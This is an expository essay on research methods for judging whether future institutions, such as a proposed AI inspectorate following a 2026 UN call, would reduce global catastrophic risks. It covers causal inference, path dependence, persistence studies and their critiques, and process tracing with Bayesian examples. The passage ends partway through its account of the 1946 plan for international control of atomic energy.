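# Research methods for long-run institutional change and the governance of global catastrophic risks

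## What makes a question about a future institution hard to study?

The governance of global catastrophic risks is a small field of study that draws on political science, law, history and risk analysis. Researchers study the treaties, agencies and other arrangements that might make nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change or a disaster caused by AI less likely or less deadly. They can examine arrangements that already exist, but governments often have to decide about ones that do not, such as a draft treaty, a proposed inspectorate or a possible hotline between two capitals. Historians, economists, statisticians and forecasters all have methods that are relevant to such decisions, though they developed most of them for other purposes.

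One such proposal came on 23 November 2026 in Bridgetown, Barbados, at the close of an AI safety summit that the United Nations and Barbados co-hosted. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, "a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The UN's scientific panel on AI had warned in June that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm", according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a page from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC).

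Nobody can say yet whether the framework would work, partly because data are missing and partly because it isn't clear what "the framework" or "work" would mean. Even the request for a framework comes in two versions. In the UN's own account, carried in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Guterres asked states to "begin discussions" on one. The call could succeed within weeks if a first meeting is enough, but if states must finish the framework, the deadline is November 2027 and failure is a real possibility.

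According to the same account, the framework should include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that need help carrying these out. The account leaves open who would do the evaluating. The UN already has two bodies for AI, the scientific panel and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council the next day that states must use both to build cooperation. But the Dialogue's first session, in July, was never meant to produce a treaty, according to GDN Online, a news site.

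A researcher can start only after settling at least five things. The right-hand column below is an invented example, which nobody has proposed.

| To settle | The call of November 2026 | One possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Independent oversight, with no overseer named | A new inspectorate with its own staff |
| Powers | Evaluation of advanced models | Inspectors may test any model above a stated size and block its release |
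| Members | All UN member states | The United States, China and at least 50 others |
| Outcome | Better management of AI risk | A lower chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity |
| Date | A framework within a year | Treaty in force by the end of 2030, risk counted up to the end of 2050 |

If such an inspectorate existed by the end of 2030, would a disaster on that scale before 2051 be less likely than without one? This question is *prospective*, meaning that it concerns what will or would happen after it is asked. It is also *institution-specific*, meaning that it concerns one fully described institution rather than institutions on average.

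Every entry in that column affects the answer, including membership. AFP, the agency behind the Express Tribune's report, called international regulation of AI "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. Two days after Bridgetown, a UN committee voted on a separate and much milder text, a Russian draft that affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that it passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and European objections. The vote is weak evidence about membership of an inspectorate, because a state can dislike a Russian draft for reasons that have little to do with AI. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

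A future institution's powers matter as much, because a study of a framework that can check compliance may have little bearing on one that cannot. Guterres argued in September that voluntary pauses would not address the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A framework with no means of checking compliance would be open to much the same complaint.

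### Institutions, governance and causal effects

An *institution* here means a lasting set of rules together with the bodies that make, apply or enforce them. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the organisation that carries out its inspections are an institution, but the Bridgetown call is not yet one.

*Governance* means steering conduct on a shared problem, through institutions or by other means. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), a survey first published in 2019, puts states, treaties and international organisations at the centre but also counts the work of expert communities, companies and campaigners. It includes these groups because a map of treaties alone would miss, for instance, most of the work of protecting against asteroids, which depends largely on scientists and engineers at national space agencies.

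A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm on a world scale, but researchers disagree about how much harm qualifies. Rhodes and Kemp require a plausible path to the loss of 10% or more of the world's population, which today means more than 800 million people. Others use a threshold of 10 million deaths, roughly eighty times lower. Two studies of "catastrophic risk" can therefore cover quite different events.

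The remaining two terms concern cause. A *counterfactual* is what would have happened had one thing, such as a treaty, been different. The *causal effect* of an institution is the difference between what happens with it and what would happen without it. In symbols, if $Y_1$ is the outcome with the institution and $Y_0$ the outcome without it, the effect is

$$Y_1 - Y_0.$$

An institution's causal effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would happen without it, but we can observe only one of these outcomes. For example, after the United States tried to use weather modification as a weapon in the Vietnam War, states agreed in 1976 on a convention, known as ENMOD, that bans hostile uses of such techniques. American research on the subject had declined sharply by 1979, and Rhodes and Kemp conclude that the convention appears to have succeeded in curtailing it. They may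 be right, but the decline alone doesn't show that the convention caused it. The war had ended in 1975, which could have reduced military interest even without a treaty. If research would have declined just as far anyway, ENMOD had no effect on it.

A researcher studying an old treaty has a record of the outcome with the treaty, $Y_1$, and has to estimate only the outcome without it, $Y_0$. For an institution that does not exist yet, the researcher has to estimate both.

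### Four questions inside one

"Would it lower the risk?" bundles together four questions:

1. Will states adopt the institution?
2. Will it last?
3. Will it change the behaviour that it targets?
4. Will that change in behaviour lower the risk?

Rhodes and Kemp's survey describes real institutions that have run into trouble at each of these points. States adopted a convention against biological weapons but not the inspections that were meant to go with it. Negotiations on a verification regime failed in the early 2000s, and nothing has replaced them. The international system for sharing influenza virus samples broke down in 2006 and 2007. The World Health Organization then revised it and added a new framework for pandemic influenza, so researchers studying whether the system "lasted" must first decide how much change counts as an ending. ENMOD shows how hard it can be to tell whether an institution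 changed behaviour.

An institution can be too weak for its purpose even when everyone complies with its rules, which is easy to overlook. In 2018 the UN's shipping agency adopted a target of halving ships' emissions from 2008 levels by 2050. Rhodes and Kemp judge that the agency's goals are inconsistent with holding warming to 2 °C. Every shipping company could therefore meet the target while the sector still did too little to stay within that limit.

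Splitting the question also guards against overconfidence, since each step can fail. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an inspectorate has a 50% chance of adoption; that, once adopted, it has a 60% chance of lasting long enough to matter; that, if it lasts, it has a 50% chance of changing what companies do; and that, if it does so, there is a 40% chance that the change lowers the risk. The chance that all four happen is

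$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.06,$$

or 6%, even though no single step looked hopeless. Each figure is conditional on the steps before it; multiplying four separately estimated chances, as if the steps had nothing to do with one another, would be a mistake.

This arithmetic has limits. The 6% is the chance of *some* reduction in risk, however small, and a small chance of a large reduction may be well worth pursuing. The steps also don't always happen in order. Companies may change their conduct during negotiations because they expect rules that never arrive. An institution may even raise the risk if its approval makes people careless. Finally, a change that makes one step more likely can make another less likely. The power to block the release of a model would probably make an inspectorate both more effective and harder for the leading AI countries to accept. It is therefore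 a mistake to multiply an estimate of adoption for a weak version by an estimate of effectiveness for a strong one.

Different methods answer different parts of the question. Histories of past negotiations and forecasters' judgments mostly help predict whether an institution will be adopted. Records of how long treaties and constitutions have survived help predict whether a new one will last. To study effects on behaviour, researchers compare members with non-members or run experiments in which people act under different rules. They also use formal models to work out what self-interested states would do under certain assumptions, which can inform predictions of both adoption and compliance. Estimating how changes in behaviour would affect risk usually requires knowledge of the hazard itself, such as how a pathogen spreads or how the climate responds to emissions. Where that knowledge is limited,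 researchers rely on expert judgment or scenarios, though some people criticise this practice.

### Four obstacles

Whatever the method, four difficulties keep coming back.

The outcome of greatest interest has rarely or never happened. No event since the first modern international organisations appeared in the nineteenth century has killed a tenth of humanity. This record is equally consistent with institutions having prevented such an event, with the event never having been likely, and with luck. Statistics on events that have not occurred can only partly separate these explanations. Researchers could instead count more frequent events, such as serious incidents and near misses, if these were listed in a public register. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres asked for greater transparency about both in Bridgetown.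 Researchers would still have to assume that whatever reduces small incidents also reduces the chance of a very large one.

There are few comparable institutions to study. To find out whether inspectors make a difference, a researcher might start with the chemical and biological weapons conventions, which have common origins and similar prohibitions. Rhodes and Kemp put the chemical weapons organisation at around 500 staff and an annual budget of about €70 million, while the biological weapons convention has a support unit of three people and no verification. But these are only two cases, and they differ in other ways. Much of the equipment and material for biological weapons also has peaceful uses, which makes cheating harder to define and detect. If states have kept one ban better than the other, either the inspectors or this difference between the weapons may be the reason. Adding cases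 means including less similar institutions, and researchers must then decide which are similar enough. Guterres compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. Aviation regulators can learn from many small accidents, but regulators of rare disasters can't, so the choice of comparison may determine a study's conclusion in advance.

States choose which institutions to join. Those that already intend to do what a treaty asks give up the least by signing it, so members may behave better than non-members even if the treaty changed nothing. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when the cases a researcher observes differ from the rest, and it is a constant problem in studies of treaties. Selection can also leave the states that matter most outside a treaty. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a decision that amounts, on one reading, to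 a moratorium on large-scale geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The United States does not belong to the convention, and Rhodes and Kemp count it among the most credible potential developers of the technology. Even if every member complied fully, researchers would learn little about the risk from a country outside. The problem is at least as serious for AI. Guterres said in Bridgetown that the capacity to turn it into a weapon lies with two countries and a limited number of companies.

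The future may also differ from the past. Most of the record concerns agreements between governments about things that governments controlled. Guterres argued that power is now moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons". If he is right, a century of treaties between states may be a poor guide to what comes next. It is also hard to judge how quickly the past goes out of date. In 2019 Rhodes and Kemp found no direct governance under international law for high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. By 2026 the UN had its scientific panel and its Global Dialogue, which a forecast that simply continued the earlier pattern could easily have missed. The earlier pattern did hold for autonomous weapons. In the same survey, Rhodes and Kemp judged that talks on regulating them were unlikely to succeed in the foreseeable future, and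 in November 2026 Guterres was still asking states to open negotiations on a binding agreement.

### Transfer

The scarcity of comparable cases and the possibility that conditions will change both raise the problem of *transfer* (also called external validity), which is whether a finding from one time, place or institution holds for another. Suppose a baker in Amsterdam has a bread recipe that has worked a thousand times. A friend follows it exactly in La Paz, some 3,600 metres above sea level, and the dough rises too fast and collapses. The thousand loaves were good evidence about baking in Amsterdam, but baking a thousand more there would not have helped the friend. The friend needs to know *why* the recipe works. Gas in the dough expands more under lower air pressure, so the friend should use less yeast at that height.

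Findings about institutions also depend on background conditions, but these are usually harder to identify than air pressure. Even if a researcher proved that inspections had reduced stocks of chemical weapons, inspections might not work as well for AI. Chemical inspectors can visit a plant and measure what is in its tanks. The success of an AI inspectorate would depend on whether its staff had anything comparable to visit and measure, and on how easily a company could hide a model from them.

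## How do institutions change over generations, and can their effects be traced?

A treaty that states sign now might have to work for a century, since the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics are unlikely to pass within a few years. To learn how such a treaty might fare, researchers can study how older institutions survived, changed or lost their purpose over similar periods, and try to measure their effects. The idea they use most is *path dependence*, a process in which early events make later reversal steadily harder.

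### Why early events can matter so much

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues that "path dependence" should refer to processes with what economists call *increasing returns*. In these processes, each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive than the alternatives, so switching becomes harder over time. Scholars often use the term more broadly to mean only that the past affects the present, which is true of nearly everything.

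Pierson, a political scientist, takes this idea from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who used it to explain how one technology can shut out a rival that might have been better. Arthur identified four conditions that favour this outcome, and all of them could apply to an international inspectorate. Setting it up costs a lot, and a competitor would have to spend that money again. Its staff improve with practice. Each state that adopts its reporting rules makes those rules more useful to the other members. Governments also tend to support whichever body they expect other governments to support, because they don't want to back one that fails.

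The Pólya urn is a model of increasing returns. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. Each red draw makes red more likely on the next draw.

What share of the balls will be red at the end? After two draws, the chance of having drawn two reds is $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{3}$. The chance of two blacks is the same, which leaves $\frac{1}{3}$ for one of each. This pattern continues. Any particular order of $k$ red and $n-k$ black draws has probability $k!(n-k)!/(n+1)!$, and there are $n!/(k!(n-k)!)$ such orders, so

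$$P(k \text{ reds in } n \text{ draws}) = \frac{n!}{k!(n-k)!} \times \frac{k!(n-k)!}{(n+1)!} = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Every possible number of reds is equally likely. As the urn fills, the share of red settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Even someone who knows the urn's rules perfectly can't usefully forecast at the start where the share will settle.

Once the urn holds 70 red and 30 black balls, the final share of red balls is much easier to forecast. If an urn holds $N$ balls and a share $p$ of them are red, the final share has mean $p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/(N+1)}$. Here the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.21/101}$, or about 0.05, so the final share will almost certainly lie between 0.6 and 0.8.

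| Red balls now | Black balls now | Expected final share of red | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 70 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 700 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

Prediction is therefore poor before a pattern sets and good afterwards, when outcomes are harder to change. Adding ten extra black balls to the urn at the very start cuts the expected final share of red from 50% to about 8%. Adding them when the urn holds 70 red and 30 black balls cuts it only from 70% to about 64%. People who design a new institution likewise have the most influence when they know least about where it will end up.

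The urn also shows that a single history reveals little about its causes. Suppose 70% of the draws in a long record are red. Early accidents may have pushed the urn there, but a coin weighted to land red 70% of the time would produce the same kind of record, and no statistical test on that one record could tell the two apart. Repeating the process would help, because a fresh urn would probably settle at a different percentage, while the coin would come out near 70% again. Historians can't repeat the process, so they look for countries or organisations that started out alike.

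Pierson suspects that many social processes, unlike the urn, have only two stable outcomes rather than a continuous range. Wars and revolutions also destroy institutions, whereas nothing in the model can destroy the urn. The forecasts in the lower rows of the table are good only as long as the rule for adding balls stays the same.

### Does this apply to politics?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that avoidable mistakes of this kind should be rare, because investors can profit from backing an option known to be better, even if it does worse at first. Pierson accepts that this argument has some merit for markets but doubts that it applies to political institutions, since no one can patent a good constitution and profit from it. Politicians also face elections within a few years, while the benefits of a reform may arrive decades later. In 1981 an adviser urged David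 Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to deal with Social Security's long-term finances. Stockman declined to spend political capital on a problem expected in 2010, which he called "some other guy's problem." The designers of institutions also often make change difficult on purpose, for example by requiring unanimity in the European Union, to bind their successors or make their own promises believable.

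Pierson's evidence that political organisations persist includes a study by the sociologist Theda Skocpol of 58 American voluntary associations. Each had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that, for groups open to one sex). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades, and ten were still above it around 2000. This is impressive, but the study included only groups that had already become enormous, so it is weak evidence about the prospects of a new body. It also can't show that increasing returns kept the groups going, since a group might last because people still want what it offers.

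The argument is probably weaker for treaties than for domestic law. Pierson's case depends partly on how rarely people can escape political rules they dislike, but states can refuse to join a treaty and can usually withdraw from one. Pierson also says that competition may matter more in international relations than in most of politics.

### Critical junctures and slow change

A *critical juncture* is a period of major change with long-lasting results. The political sociologists Seymour Lipset and Stein Rokkan introduced the idea in 1967 to explain why European party systems still reflected much older conflicts, such as those between church and state.

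An institution can persist for different reasons than the ones that created it. China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States received permanent seats on the UN Security Council because they were victors in the Second World War. Those seats, including the Soviet one now held by Russia, survive because any amendment to the UN Charter needs ratification by all five permanent members, so each can block the loss of its own seat. This rule protects even France, which would probably not get a permanent seat if states designed the council today. Pierson argues that a claim about a critical juncture is incomplete without a mechanism of this sort, because otherwise there is no reason for the juncture's effects to last. Pierson adds that the triggering event can be small if it comes early enough.

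Many institutions change without such a break. The sociologist Wolfgang Streeck and the political scientists Kathleen Thelen and James Mahoney have described several ways this happens.

In *layering*, people add new rules on top of old ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It already had inspection agreements with many states when its board approved a model "additional protocol" in 1997. States that accept the protocol give inspectors more information and wider access, and their older agreements stay in force.

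*Drift* occurs when the rules stay the same but the world around them changes. Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college, are an example. Lawmakers did not tie the grants to inflation, and over time the grants have done less to narrow the gap between rich and poor students.

In *conversion*, people use existing rules or organizations for a new purpose. Governments created the International Monetary Fund in the 1940s largely to support a system of fixed exchange rates. After that system collapsed in the early 1970s, the fund focused increasingly on lending to countries in financial trouble and attaching conditions to the loans.

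*Displacement* means that new rules replace old ones, as in Britain's move to metric measures. Pierson uses this case to show that a government can sometimes shift a whole society to another path, though here switching was fairly cheap and the main difficulty was getting everyone to do it at the same time. The change is incomplete, and British road signs still give distances in miles.

Drift is the easiest of these to miss, because a researcher who reads only the text of a treaty will find no change. The hypothetical inspectorate, for example, may test any AI model above a stated size. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models below that size, the inspectorate would keep its legal powers but lose most of its usefulness.

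### Telling a juncture from slow change

A researcher first needs closely spaced observations of both what people do and what the rules require. Someone who looks at an institution only once every fifty years will see a sudden break even if it changed a little each year. Records from the time should also show that decision-makers had more than one workable option and might have chosen differently. Researchers can check this with process tracing, which tests each link in a supposed causal chain against documents and testimony.

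Comparison with other cases can also help test whether a supposed juncture caused later differences. The juncture is a more credible cause if two countries were alike before it and grew apart afterwards, and a less credible one if they were already growing apart. Later attempts at reform can test whether increasing returns keep an institution in place. If they do, reversal should become harder over time, so a reform that would have been easy five years after the juncture should meet strong resistance after fifty. If reform is equally easy at both dates, something other than increasing returns explains the institution's persistence.

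These tests don't always give a clear answer. The 1997 protocol followed a shock that fits the idea of a "juncture", the discovery after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme. But the result fits "layering", because the protocol was added on top of older agreements and states adopted it one by one over many years. More generally, Pierson concedes the political scientist Barbara Geddes's point that arguments about sequences involve many variables and usually few cases, so several rival explanations may fit the same history.

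### Measuring an effect across centuries

Since the early 2000s, many economists have tried to use statistics to get around the shortage of cases. *Persistence studies* link a historical event to outcomes in the same places today, often across dozens of countries or hundreds of districts. *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001), one of the founding works, estimates how much institutions affect national income.

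Acemoglu and colleagues measured institutions with a commercial index of how safe foreign investors' property was from government seizure. They averaged each country's score, from 0 to 10 (safest), over 1985 to 1995. Among 64 former colonies, countries with higher scores were much richer. That correlation can't establish that good institutions cause wealth. Rich countries may be able to afford better institutions, some third factor may produce both, and the experts who assign the scores may rate countries more favorably when they know they are rich.

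To deal with this, they used an *instrumental variable*. This is something that shifts the supposed cause but has no effect on the outcome except through that cause. Their instrument was the death rate that European settlers would have faced in each colony, which they estimated mostly from the records of soldiers between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. They proposed the following chain:

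settler mortality → European settlement → early institutions → present institutions → present income

Many Europeans settled where they could expect to survive, as in New Zealand, and demanded the legal protections they knew from home. Where disease killed Europeans quickly, colonial powers tended to set up what Acemoglu and colleagues call "extractive states" to move wealth to Europe. The researchers' extreme example is the Belgian Congo. After independence, local elites often took over and kept these arrangements. Guatemala, for example, had forced labour until 1945.

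The reasons they give for this persistence are close to Arthur's and Pierson's. Institutions that restrain a government are expensive to build, so a new elite that inherits them may keep them, while one that inherits extractive institutions may prefer to use those. A small ruling group gains more per head from extraction than a large one. People who have invested in skills or property under a set of rules will also defend those rules.

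The calculation has two stages. First, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated how institutions vary with mortality. A rise of one unit in the logarithm of mortality (a factor of about 2.7) went with a drop of 0.61 points in the institutional score. They then estimated how much income changes for each point of the score that mortality can account for. With a single instrument and no other variables, this amounts to dividing one slope by another:

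$$\text{effect of institutions} = \frac{\text{change in log income per unit of log mortality}}{\text{change in score per unit of log mortality}} = \frac{-0.573}{-0.61} \approx 0.94.$$

They report the figures of 0.61 and 0.94, from which 0.573 follows. The estimate of 0.94 has a standard error of 0.16 and implies that one extra point on the ten-point scale multiplies income per person by about 2.6 in the long run. They calculate that raising Nigeria's institutions to the level of Chile's could make Nigeria up to seven times richer. The actual income gap between the two countries was about elevenfold.

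The result depends on two assumptions. Settler mortality must have shaped institutions, which researchers can check in the data. It must also affect present income only through institutions, an assumption called the *exclusion restriction*, which is harder to check. The most obvious threat is that the diseases that killed settlers may still make people poor. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that malaria and yellow fever were far deadlier to newcomers than to adults who had grown up with them. British troops in Bengal and Madras died at rates of 70 to 170 per 1,000 a year, compared with 11 to 13 per 1,000 for local troops serving alongside them. When Acemoglu and colleagues controlled for present-day malaria, the estimate fell to 0.69 but remained statistically significant.

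Settlers might also have affected income through something other than institutions, such as schooling, skills or trading links with Europe. When Acemoglu and colleagues controlled for the share of the population with European ancestry, the estimate barely changed. They also ran statistical tests using European settlement and early institutions as extra instruments, and found no sign that mortality affected income directly. These tests offer limited reassurance because all the instruments come from the same chain of events and, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge, such tests can miss a problem that the instruments share.

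The estimate depends on which countries are in the sample. It drops to 0.58 without the African countries and rises to 1.28 without the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Within Africa, the link between mortality and institutions is considerably weaker, and the effect on income is no longer significant on the main measure.

Limits on the power of rulers in 1900 account for only about 20% of the variation in the institutional score nine decades later. The real continuity may be stronger, because the two measures are rough and cover different things, but a country's institutions in 1900 were still far from a complete guide to those it had in the 1990s.

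### The dispute over the death rates

The economist David Albouy re-examined the mortality figures in a working paper with the same main title as the original article. *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Albouy, 2008) reports that only 28 of the 64 countries had a death rate from within their own borders. Acemoglu and colleagues had given the other 36 a rate from elsewhere, and several of these choices look odd. They used rates from French military campaigns in western Mali for Niger, Cameroon, Angola and Uganda, among others. Mali's own rate, 2,940 deaths per 1,000 soldiers a year, came from a yellow fever epidemic that killed 49% of an expedition in two months. The rate can exceed 1,000 because the measure assumes that a new soldier replaces each one who dies. For sixteen Latin American countries, the figures rested on the deaths of 19 bishops, which Acemoglu and colleagues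 had multiplied by 4.25 to make them comparable with the deaths of soldiers.

Albouy's other main objection is that the original data mixed death rates for soldiers in barracks with rates for soldiers on campaign, who had worse water, food and shelter and died of disease more often. Campaign rates were used more often for countries that are now poor and have weak property rights. That would make mortality and bad institutions appear linked even if they were not.

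When Albouy removed the borrowed mortality rates and controlled for the source of each figure, the link between mortality and institutions nearly vanished. This undermines the whole calculation, because the method estimates the effect of institutions by dividing by the size of that link. If the link could be zero, the effect could be arbitrarily large, and Albouy found that the margin of error was often infinite.

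Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011) answer a later version of this critique of their work in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*. They agree that some of the highest death rates were unrepresentative, so they cap all rates at 250 per 1,000, a ceiling suggested by a leading nineteenth-century authority on military mortality, and find that their results become stronger. They call it arbitrary to throw out almost 60% of the sample when other historical evidence exists for many of those places. They also argue that soldiers did much the same things on most colonial "campaigns" as at other times, and that Albouy labelled campaigns inconsistently. They report that the result holds even in the 28 countries that Albouy accepts, once they apply the cap or leave out one outlier, Gambia.

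The cap has a historical basis, and Acemoglu and colleagues say that ceilings of 100, 350 or 400 give similar results, so they did not simply pick a convenient number. But the result is fragile, because it can appear or disappear depending on how one small country out of 28 is treated. The standard error of 0.16 covers chance variation within one version of the data but not the uncertainty about which version is right, which seems to be larger. Colonial history probably did affect property rights and income, but the estimate of 0.94 is too uncertain to treat as a known constant.

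### Noise that looks like history

A broader criticism of persistence studies is that neighbouring places don't provide independent evidence, because they resemble each other in climate, crops, religion, trade and much else. If 64 countries consist of 16 groups of four near-identical neighbours, they contain about as much information as 16 countries, and the true standard error is twice what a calculation that treats all 64 as independent would give. Two unrelated variables can also look strongly correlated merely because both change gradually from north to south.

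The economist Morgan Kelly tested published persistence studies by replacing their historical variables with artificial noise that varied smoothly across the map. The noise often predicted the modern outcome as well as the historical variable did. Timothy Conley and Kelly later reviewed 30 prominent persistence articles from leading journals. After they corrected the standard errors, few of the results came close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

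There are reasonable replies to Conley and Kelly's criticism. The size of the correction depends on how far apart two places must be before a researcher treats them as independent, and no distance is obviously right. Real historical influences also spread smoothly across maps, so a severe correction can hide a true effect as well as remove a false one. The best answer is to use evidence that does not depend on a single large map. For instance, a researcher can compare villages on either side of a vanished border, where climate and crops are nearly the same, or show the mechanism at work in the centuries between. For studies with several dozen countries and one modern outcome, the criticism is serious, and high reported significance is not convincing by itself.

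When Acemoglu and colleagues allowed for differences between continents, their estimate stayed almost the same, at 0.98, but its standard error nearly doubled to 0.30. They reported that allowing for disease environments shared between countries made little difference to their standard errors. Albouy made a similar correction for shared death rates and found that it noticeably weakened the results.

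Some historians object that a study connecting 1700 with 2000 can skip everything in between, including periods when the institution disappeared or worked quite differently. In 2025, Morten Jerven and Marvin Suesse examined long-term trends in African institutions and found that some prominent results about the continent did not replicate.

### What centuries can say about a new institution

Even if all these problems were solved and the estimate of 0.94 were exactly right, we could infer very little from it about whether a particular inspectorate would lower the risk of catastrophe. The estimate measures how a broad bundle of property rights, courts and limits on government affects income. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that they treat institutions largely as a "black box" and that their results do not identify the concrete steps that would improve them. They also deny that colonial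 history determines a country's future, and point to Japan after 1868 and South Korea in the 1960s as countries that gained from changing their institutions.

The mechanisms transfer better than the numerical estimates. Someone designing an inspectorate can ask who would lose money or status if it closed after ten years, since those people will defend it, and how members would change its rules. Requiring unanimity helps protect a good design from attack, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct. Because AI changes so fast, drift may be a bigger danger than abolition, which is an argument for letting the inspectorate update its technical thresholds without a new treaty.

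Knowing the mechanism also helps predict what might end a pattern. In a 2026 study, Vlad Surdea-Hernea and Letitia-Elena-Maria Roman traced part of the corruption in Romanian health care to the period of Ottoman influence. They found that the COVID-19 pandemic considerably weakened this legacy. On their account, a crisis breaks a legacy when it disrupts the everyday behaviour that sustains it, and a crisis of the same size that doesn't disrupt this behaviour may have little effect. This is one case, but it fits Pierson's view that change comes when something erodes or overwhelms the mechanism that maintains stability.

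Some scholars of American political development, the field that studies how institutions in the United States formed and changed, want to use such mechanisms to look ahead. In an article in the field's main journal, they argue that threats such as climate change and the erosion of democracy are too serious for researchers to keep looking mainly backwards. They checked the conclusions of 68 articles that the journal had published since 2016 and found that only 23 mentioned the future. Just 14 sentences in the whole set concerned the future of real-world politics. They propose "process projection", in which a researcher takes a mechanism found in past cases and follows it forward along several possible paths, asking which choices leaders will face and where each choice would probably lead.

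The proposal is sensible, although it acknowledges that qualitative research is poor at estimating how likely each path is. It should work best for institutions that have already settled, like the urn with 70 red balls, because the researcher knows which mechanism to project. For an institution that does not exist yet, the same exercise can identify early decisions that will be hard to undo, such as who gets a veto and who pays. Estimating its chance of survival requires different evidence, starting with how long similar institutions have lasted.

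## What can one historical case show?

Before researchers can compare institutions or count how many survived, they have to work out what happened in each one and why. For some questions, a single case is nearly all they have. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority take over dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, including American ones. The plan had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study it for lessons about AI. They regard it as a rare moment when influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving up that monopoly.

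### Weighing a clue

*Process tracing* is a method for explaining an outcome in a single case. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the researcher's questions and hypotheses, and teaches it partly through a Sherlock Holmes story. The researcher lists rival explanations of the outcome, writes down what the letters, minutes and memoirs should contain if each were true, and then checks those sources.

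How much a clue matters depends on two probabilities: the chance of finding it if the explanation is right, and the chance of finding it if the explanation is wrong. Suppose a researcher gives an explanation a 30% chance before opening the archive (the *prior*). She thinks a certain kind of letter would turn up with probability 0.8 if the explanation is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. She finds the letter, and Bayes' rule gives her new probability:

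$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.8}{0.30 \times 0.8 + 0.70 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63.$$

A clue that fits the explanation four times better than the alternative has moved it only from unlikely to somewhat likely, a smaller change than most people would expect. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) regard a ratio of 4 as noticeable but not decisive. They suggest keeping "decisive" for ratios of around 1,000, which would have raised the researcher's confidence in the explanation from 30% to 99.8%.

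They also warn against comparing an explanation only with its negation, because the negation can include very different explanations. Suppose two rival explanations each have a prior of 0.35, and the letter has a probability of 0.1 under the first and 0.3 under the second. The average is still 0.2, so the favoured explanation still ends at 0.63. But the first rival falls to 0.09 and the second only to 0.28, so the researcher knows which one to investigate next.

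A second letter with the same ratio would raise the probability from 0.63 to 0.87, but only if it adds new evidence; if its writer merely repeated the first letter, it should hardly change the probability.

Political scientists often sort clues into four tests, whose names come from Stephen Van Evera's work. Collier separates them by whether passing is necessary, sufficient, both or neither for accepting an explanation. The same idea works with probabilities. The figures below are invented and start from a prior probability of 0.30.

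| Test | Chance of the clue if the explanation is right | Chance if it is wrong | Probability after finding the clue | Probability after a search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

If Stalin was determined to have a bomb in 1946, there must have been a Soviet bomb programme. This is a hoop test, because the claim fails without a programme but gains little support from one. A written order to refuse an American offer whatever its terms would be a smoking gun, which strongly supports the claim. The lack of one would prove little, since Stalin could have given the order aloud. A hostile article in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, is a straw in the wind, which is weak evidence whether or not it is found. Doubly decisive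 evidence, which would confirm the claim if found and refute it if absent, is rare.

Fairfield and Charman would drop these names because evidence differs only in degree. They cite a methodologist's example of a "smoking gun" with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, which give a ratio of only 4, the same as the letter's.

### The plan and the counterproposal

The American plan began in March 1946 with a report from a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of it. They thought inspection alone could not work, because states would still own the mines and plants. They proposed that a United Nations authority own all the uranium and run every activity with military uses. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that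 no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its facilities in stages and its bombs last.

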